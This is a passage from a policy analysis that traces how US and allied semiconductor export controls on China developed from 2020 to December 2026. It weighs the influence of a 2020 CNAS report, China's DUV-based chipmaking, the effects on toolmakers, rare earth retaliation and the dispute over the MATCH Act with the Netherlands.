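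American companies bore the risk. Applied Materials cut its sales forecast for the quarter by about $400 million, and shares in Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research each fell more than 18 percent, according to CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*. If Japanese and Dutch companies had taken over the lost business, the policy could have "backfired disastrously", according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. But the Japanese and Dutch governments agreed to join in late January 2023. Some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding" because details remained open.

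Japan's controls on 23 types of chipmaking tools took effect in July 2023. The Dutch controls followed in September and covered ASML's more advanced DUV machines, among others. Neither government named China in its rules. South Korea and Singapore, the other two partners the report had proposed, did not adopt matching controls.

The allies' laws also gave them fewer options than Washington had. In their CSIS study, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, Allen and Goldston (2025) compare controls on listed products, particular buyers, uses and services, and find important gaps between the American and allied systems. The October 2022 rules relied on all four types of control. An ally that could restrict only listed products might block the sale of a new machine while its engineers kept servicing old ones. Allen and Goldston also judge the traditional multilateral regimes too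 slow and inflexible for such controls. The 2020 report noted the need for allies but did not examine what their laws allowed.

### Wider controls and the first outbound rules

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by making the A800 for China, a chip whose slower data link put it below one of the rules' two thresholds. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition and judged chips by their total performance and their performance relative to size. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries to prevent resale to China, and controlled more chipmaking tools.

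In December 2024 BIS added 24 types of chipmaking tool to its controls, restricted the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, and put 140 more entities on the Entity List. It also extended US jurisdiction over foreign-made tools but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. Tools made in South Korea and Singapore, two countries the report had proposed recruiting, got no exemption. In its last days the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for advanced AI chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for close allies. By then chip controls were far broader than the "rare and targeted" ones the report had called for.

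Biden also addressed the report's largest gap on investment by restricting American investment in Chinese technology companies. Under an August 2023 order, the Treasury wrote rules for investments in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and some AI systems. The rules banned some of these investments and required investors to notify the Treasury of others. The ban covered companies making the main kinds of chipmaking tools. The rules took effect on 2 January 2025.

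Progress was slower on surveillance. In July 2024 BIS proposed controls on exports to foreign police and security agencies, which were fairly close to the report's end-use proposal, but it had not finalized them by January 2025. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Ratner and colleagues had proposed more detailed discussions.

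| Proposal in the 2020 report | Measures by January 2025 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Broad limits on chipmaking tools for China | Rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024, aimed mainly at advanced chips | Close, but narrower |
| Joint tool controls with four partners | Dutch and Japanese controls, 2023 | Two of four |
| Rare, targeted controls on chips | Countrywide limits on AI chips | Contradicted |
| Block parts for Huawei's 5G, with care over phones | Huawei rules of 2020, covering both | Exceeded |
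| Exemption for standards bodies | Exemption for less sensitive technology | Mostly matched |
| End-use control on surveillance | Proposed in 2024, not final | Unfinished |
| One technology group of democracies | Several smaller, non-binding groups | Partial |
| Share foundries with allies, since onshoring costs too much | $39 billion for factories in the US | Contradicted |
| Disclosure of company owners | Corporate Transparency Act | Matched, but closed register |
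| Delisting of unaudited companies | Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act | Matched |
| No proposal for outbound screening | Treasury rules, 2025 | Exceeded |

### Did the report cause any of it?

Several of the authors took government jobs in which they could influence policy. In February 2021 Ratner took charge of a 15-member Pentagon task force on China, which had four months to report. He was assistant secretary of defence for Indo-Pacific security affairs from July 2021 to January 2025. Rush Doshi worked on China at the National Security Council. Daleep Singh was deputy national security adviser for international economics in 2021–22 and again from 2024, and Peter Harrell was a senior White House official for international economics. Elizabeth Rosenberg became an assistant secretary of the Treasury, responsible for policy on illicit finance, and Susanna Blume ran the Pentagon's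 cost assessment office.

None of these posts dealt mainly with chip controls. Ratner's task force did not publish its findings, so it is unclear whether they covered chipmaking tools. The Pentagon votes on Entity List decisions, but Ratner's office dealt with military relations in the region, and a separate Pentagon agency reviews export licences. Doshi, Singh and Harrell were better placed to join White House discussions, though taking part would be weak evidence that they proposed the policy. Singh was out of government when BIS issued the October 2022 rules. The officials who presented those rules, Estevez, Thea Kendler and Matthew Axelrod, did not co-write the report.

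People from CSET had a more direct connection. Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET fellow, led the National Security Council's technology directorate, and Saif Khan also worked there. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was a White House technology adviser in 2021 and 2022. Khan had published a brief recommending joint controls on chipmaking tools in December 2019, the month CNAS delivered its study to the Pentagon. His longer 2021 paper was also closer to the eventual rules, because it specified which tools to control and singled out supercomputers.

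The National Security Commission on AI was another possible source. Congress had created it in the same 2018 act that ordered the CNAS study. In March 2021 the commission recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan adopt a presumption of denial for sales of EUV and advanced DUV machines to China. Sullivan gave his September 2022 speech at a conference of the commission's private successor. But the commission had set a goal of staying two generations ahead, much like the policy he was abandoning, so he did not simply adopt its views.

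The Trump administration was already acting on some of these ideas before the CNAS report came out. Its officials had lobbied the Dutch over ASML's EUV machine and put Huawei on the Entity List. Matthew Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser, later considered further chip restrictions with Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands as a way to deter Beijing (Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*). Support for working with allies on chips was not limited to CNAS or Democrats.

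There is some evidence of direct contact between CNAS and Estevez, the official in charge. Speaking at CNAS on 27 October 2022, Estevez said he had called his host before taking the job (CNAS 2022). The transcript names the host only as "Martin", probably Martijn Rasser, one of the report's authors. But Estevez said he had called about an article on the importance of BIS, and he did not mention the 2020 report in that remark. When BIS explained the October 2022 rules, it cited its own earlier rules and an intelligence assessment, but no think tanks. Agencies rarely credit think tanks in regulations, so this omission is little evidence for or against the report's influence.

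The matches in the table are therefore weaker evidence of influence than they look. The delisting and ownership bills were already before Congress, Trump officials were already working on Huawei and EUV, and CSET was making the case for joint tool controls at the same time as CNAS. The report may have helped make these ideas respectable in both parties, and its authors may have argued for them in meetings that left no public record. But the government would probably have received the same proposals without the report. Where the report advised the government to do less, by allowing chips to be sold freely and not subsidising factories at home, Washington did the opposite.

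## What happened to the chipmaking-tool strategy by December 2026

No Chinese foundry has been able to buy an EUV lithography machine, and China still makes only a small share of the world's advanced AI chips. But by 2022 SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips made with older DUV machines that ASML could lawfully supply.

### What Chinese foundries can make

Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres describe this gap in *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The gap concerns immersion DUV machines, which print finer lines by using a layer of water between the lens and the silicon. ASML ships 90 percent of them. SMIC uses these machines to expose the most critical layers of a chip two to four times. Its 5-nanometre process is estimated to cost 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, and as few as 20 percent of the chips may work.

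Fedasiuk and Torres also estimated how many chips China could make this way. ASML shipped 129 suitable machines in 2024, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of sales, so China probably received about 90. Each machine can make at most 2.4 million passes over silicon wafers a year. Allowing for the repeated exposures each wafer needs, they concluded that one year's purchases could support several million wafers of 7-nanometre chips. They therefore expected China to be able to make the 1.6 million processor dies (single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that Huawei wanted for its AI chips in 2026.

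This is a loose upper limit, because it assumes that every machine runs at its rated speed every hour of the year and makes only advanced chips. The paper's own numbers also suggest that a lack of lithography machines is not Huawei's main problem. If a wafer holds about 80 of Huawei's large dies and only one in five works, 1.6 million good dies take about 100,000 wafers, a small fraction of several million. Yet Fedasiuk and Torres put China's current production at only 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. Poor yields, a shortage of memory or some other problem is probably holding production back, so a ban on further DUV sales might have little effect for some years.

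Servicing may matter more. Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does it on site in China. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told a House subcommittee that China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help. He had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, so he was partly judging his own work when he called the controls "working—but not well enough". He blamed the differences between American and allied rules:

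| Sales and services to China | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Tools needed for advanced chips, to any buyer | Ban | Ban, except on some DUV machines |
| Less advanced tools, to advanced factories | Ban | No general ban |
| Servicing at advanced factories | Ban | Few limits |
| Components, to Chinese toolmakers | Ban for most large firms | No ban, except on parts designed for controlled tools |

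According to McGuire, SMIC's most advanced factory has lost access to all American technology but has kept expanding and improving its yields with tools and maintenance from allied countries. The 2020 report had warned that this would happen if the United States acted alone. The allies did join, but their controls left out enough for the factory to grow.

### Did the controls hurt American toolmakers?

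Ratner and his co-authors accepted that American toolmakers would lose sales in China and, as a result, some of their money for research. Two CSIS papers reach different conclusions about whether this happened.

William Reinsch and two colleagues argue in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, written for CSIS, that the controls "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American tools. They say Chinese chipmakers no longer trust American suppliers and are replacing them with suppliers from China and third countries. They advise Washington to limit further unilateral controls and offer allies new incentives to join. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the study.

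Gregory Allen reached a different view in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which the RAND Corporation funded. He collected the six largest toolmakers' revenue from China from their financial reports for 2016 to 2024, with the last year partly estimated. At the three American firms, revenue from China grew faster than revenue from the rest of the world every year. He also found that China had wanted to replace foreign tools long before the controls. A 2015 government roadmap called for Chinese firms to supply 30 percent of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips by 2025. Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly after 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021, which does not fit the idea that the 2022 controls set off a boom. But the figures leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, where much of the new work may have taken place.

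The two papers conflict less than they seem to. American firms can earn more in China while losing market share, because the Chinese market has grown so fast. Allen thinks the most likely reason for the growth is that Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling tools before the next round of controls, in which case some of those sales would otherwise have come in later years. His sources also told him that Chinese customers were asking toolmakers to remove US citizens from their supply chains and ship from outside the United States, much as Reinsch would expect. American firms had already moved a lot of production abroad, so they kept the revenue while the United States probably lost factory jobs. Their tool sales to China were 1.1 times the value of American tool exports to China in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024.

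To settle the question, researchers would need figures for what Chinese factories have bought since the stockpiling ended, broken down by type of tool, type of factory and nationality of the supplier. If American firms lost share in older factories, where their tools are still legal, while Japanese and Dutch firms kept theirs, Reinsch would look right. If all foreign suppliers lost share, Chinese industrial policy would be the likelier cause. If American firms lost share only in advanced factories, the problem would be the gap between American and allied rules, which both McGuire and Reinsch complain about. McGuire, unlike Reinsch, wants Washington to apply its rules to allied companies until their governments match them.

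The stockpiling seems to have ended, at least at ASML. China provided more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024 but about 20 percent by December 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). Growing demand elsewhere and tighter Dutch rules may explain part of the fall.

China has pushed harder to replace foreign tools. In 2023, Chinese firms supplied between 9.6 and 15 percent of the tools bought in China, according to estimates Allen collected. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. It also reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Fedasiuk and Torres write that SMIC has been testing an immersion machine designed for 28-nanometre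 chips for use at 7 nanometres. They cite this as a reason to control foreign machines by what they can do, but this machine is Chinese, so foreign controls on finished tools would not apply to it.

The strategy's value depends on how long China takes to become independent in chipmaking tools, and it does not yet appear close. McGuire thought that a factory with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90-nanometre chips, a 2004 technology. ASML's chief executive said in late 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years from matching ASML's best machines, though the prototype suggests that this estimate may be too long.

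### The affiliates rule and China's minerals

Until September 2025, a company owned by a firm on the Entity List could usually keep buying American goods if it was not listed itself. BIS ended this with its affiliates rule of 29 September, which extended the restrictions to any company owned 50 percent or more by listed firms, directly or through other companies. BIS added together the stakes of different listed owners, so a company owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 25 percent by another was covered. Chinese chipmakers often set up new subsidiaries, and BIS would no longer have to find and list each one.

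China responded by tightening export controls on rare earths, on which it has a near-monopoly. It had already required export licences for seven of these metals in April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs. On 9 October it announced licence requirements for five more, and for goods made abroad that contained at least 0.1 percent by value of certain Chinese rare earths. Officials would review sales case by case if the materials were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or the tools that make them. These terms closely resembled the American controls. China had probably been preparing the measures for some time, but its commerce ministry named the affiliates rule among its grievances.

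Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed on a truce. China suspended its October measures for a year, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November, after it had been in force for six weeks. The United States later extended that suspension to 10 January 2027.

"Rising to the China Challenge" had not considered this kind of retaliation. By 2025 China could use rare earths to make the United States withdraw an export control, and new mines and processing plants elsewhere were years from replacing Chinese supply. This leverage stopped Washington from adding a major new rule, but the older controls on chips and tools survived the truce.

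### Selling AI chips again

The second Trump administration moved partway back towards the 2020 report's advice on chips themselves. In May 2025 it announced it would drop Biden's worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In April it had stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, but it reversed that decision in July and then asked for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 in return for 25 percent.

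BIS put this into a rule in January 2026, replacing its presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review of licence applications. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the performance measure BIS used in 2022, when the threshold was 4,800. Sellers had to have the chips tested in the United States and could ship China no more than half as many as they sold to American customers. Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits to China.

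Supporters of these sales argued, much as Ratner and colleagues had, that China would stay dependent on American chips if it could buy them. But Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, partly on security grounds. A country determined to build its own industry can turn down foreign chips, or buy them only until its own are good enough. In that case, selling chips gives Chinese AI developers more computing power but gives the United States little lasting leverage.

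Chinese developers can also rent advanced chips in data centres abroad and use them over the internet. Controls on chip sales do not clearly cover this, and in November 2026 the US government addressed it with a rule on remote access to computing power.

Two other measures filled gaps in the 2020 report. The defence act that Trump signed on 18 December 2025 gave the Treasury's restrictions on outbound investment a permanent legal basis and added fields such as hypersonic missiles. The same month, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom signed its declaration at the start. Pax Silica resembles the technology grouping that Ratner and colleagues wanted, and its membership suits the chip industry better than the one they listed. But the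 declaration is not binding, and the Netherlands attended the first meeting without signing.

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to deal with the differences McGuire had described. According to the American Enterprise Institute, it would ban the sale and servicing of "choke point" tools bound for China, including immersion DUV machines. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies.

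The foreign direct product rule already gives the United States the legal means to restrict exports of ASML's machines, because they contain American technology, such as light sources from the California company Cymer. The MATCH Act would let the Netherlands and Japan keep the exemption from the rule they received in December 2024 only if they matched the American controls.

Pete Ricketts, the Republican senator leading the effort, argues that the United States must keep advanced tools out of China to stop it from building its own chip industry, 葉 reports. The evidence on SMIC's most advanced factory gives him a fairly good case for restricting servicing. His case for blocking new DUV machines is weaker because China already has so many.

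The Dutch government has opposed the bill since at least June, when ministers went to Washington for the second time in a short period (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November it told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and might leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

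Estimates of the damage to ASML vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. 葉 reports that JPMorgan expects the controls to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. If China still accounted for about 20 percent of sales by then, ASML would be losing roughly half of its Chinese business, or losing more and replacing some of it elsewhere. That would be a serious loss, but a much smaller one than Sjoerdsma fears.

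Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to a Politico story relayed by Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own stake, since Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that European controls were effective and there was "no leakage". This may be true of the goods that Europe controls, but American critics are complaining about the machines and services it leaves uncontrolled. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that Brussels was already considering how it might retaliate.

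Two days later the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", and Emmanuel Macron said Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure. Chen (2026) credits Reuters for these remarks in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chinese experts quoted in the article objected that the United States was violating free trade and urged other countries to protect their autonomy. China gains from any split between Washington and its allies, and its own October 2025 rare earth rules claimed a similar power over goods made abroad.

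The MATCH Act was not yet law in early December. The House had passed its version of the 2027 defence act in July, and the bill's supporters were trying to get it into the final text before the holiday recess. According to 葉, a senior European official said the White House had told the Europeans that the bill was Congress's initiative alone. trend's *Niederländischer Minister will ASML-Beschränkung verhindern* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma's spokeswoman announced on 7 December that he would fly to the United States that Wednesday to argue against the bill.

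### How far agreement could go

"Rising to the China Challenge" assumed that diplomacy could persuade allies to restrict tool sales to China, and it did so for EUV machines in 2019 and a wider set of tools in 2023. But the 2023 agreement cost the allies less than it seemed to at the time. ASML sold China nearly $12 billion of equipment in 2024, the first full year of the Dutch controls, because Chinese chipmakers were buying everything they still could. The MATCH Act would make the Netherlands give up much of its remaining business in China when sales there have already fallen, and it relies mainly on a threat to get the Dutch to cooperate.

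The bill would give Japan and the Netherlands five months to bring their own controls into force, a deadline that would make agreement harder. After the American rules of October 2022, the two countries agreed in principle in less than four months, but their controls took nine and eleven months, respectively, to come into force.

European governments have not rejected joint controls in principle. Šefčovič offered to deepen coordination with the United States "through dialogue and on an equal footing", though he named no machine or service that Europe would restrict. A narrower deal on servicing advanced factories might be possible, since it would cost ASML less than a ban on DUV sales and might slow SMIC sooner. The Dutch would still risk Chinese retaliation. China showed in 2025 that it could use rare earths against the United States, and ASML and its suppliers would be an easier target.
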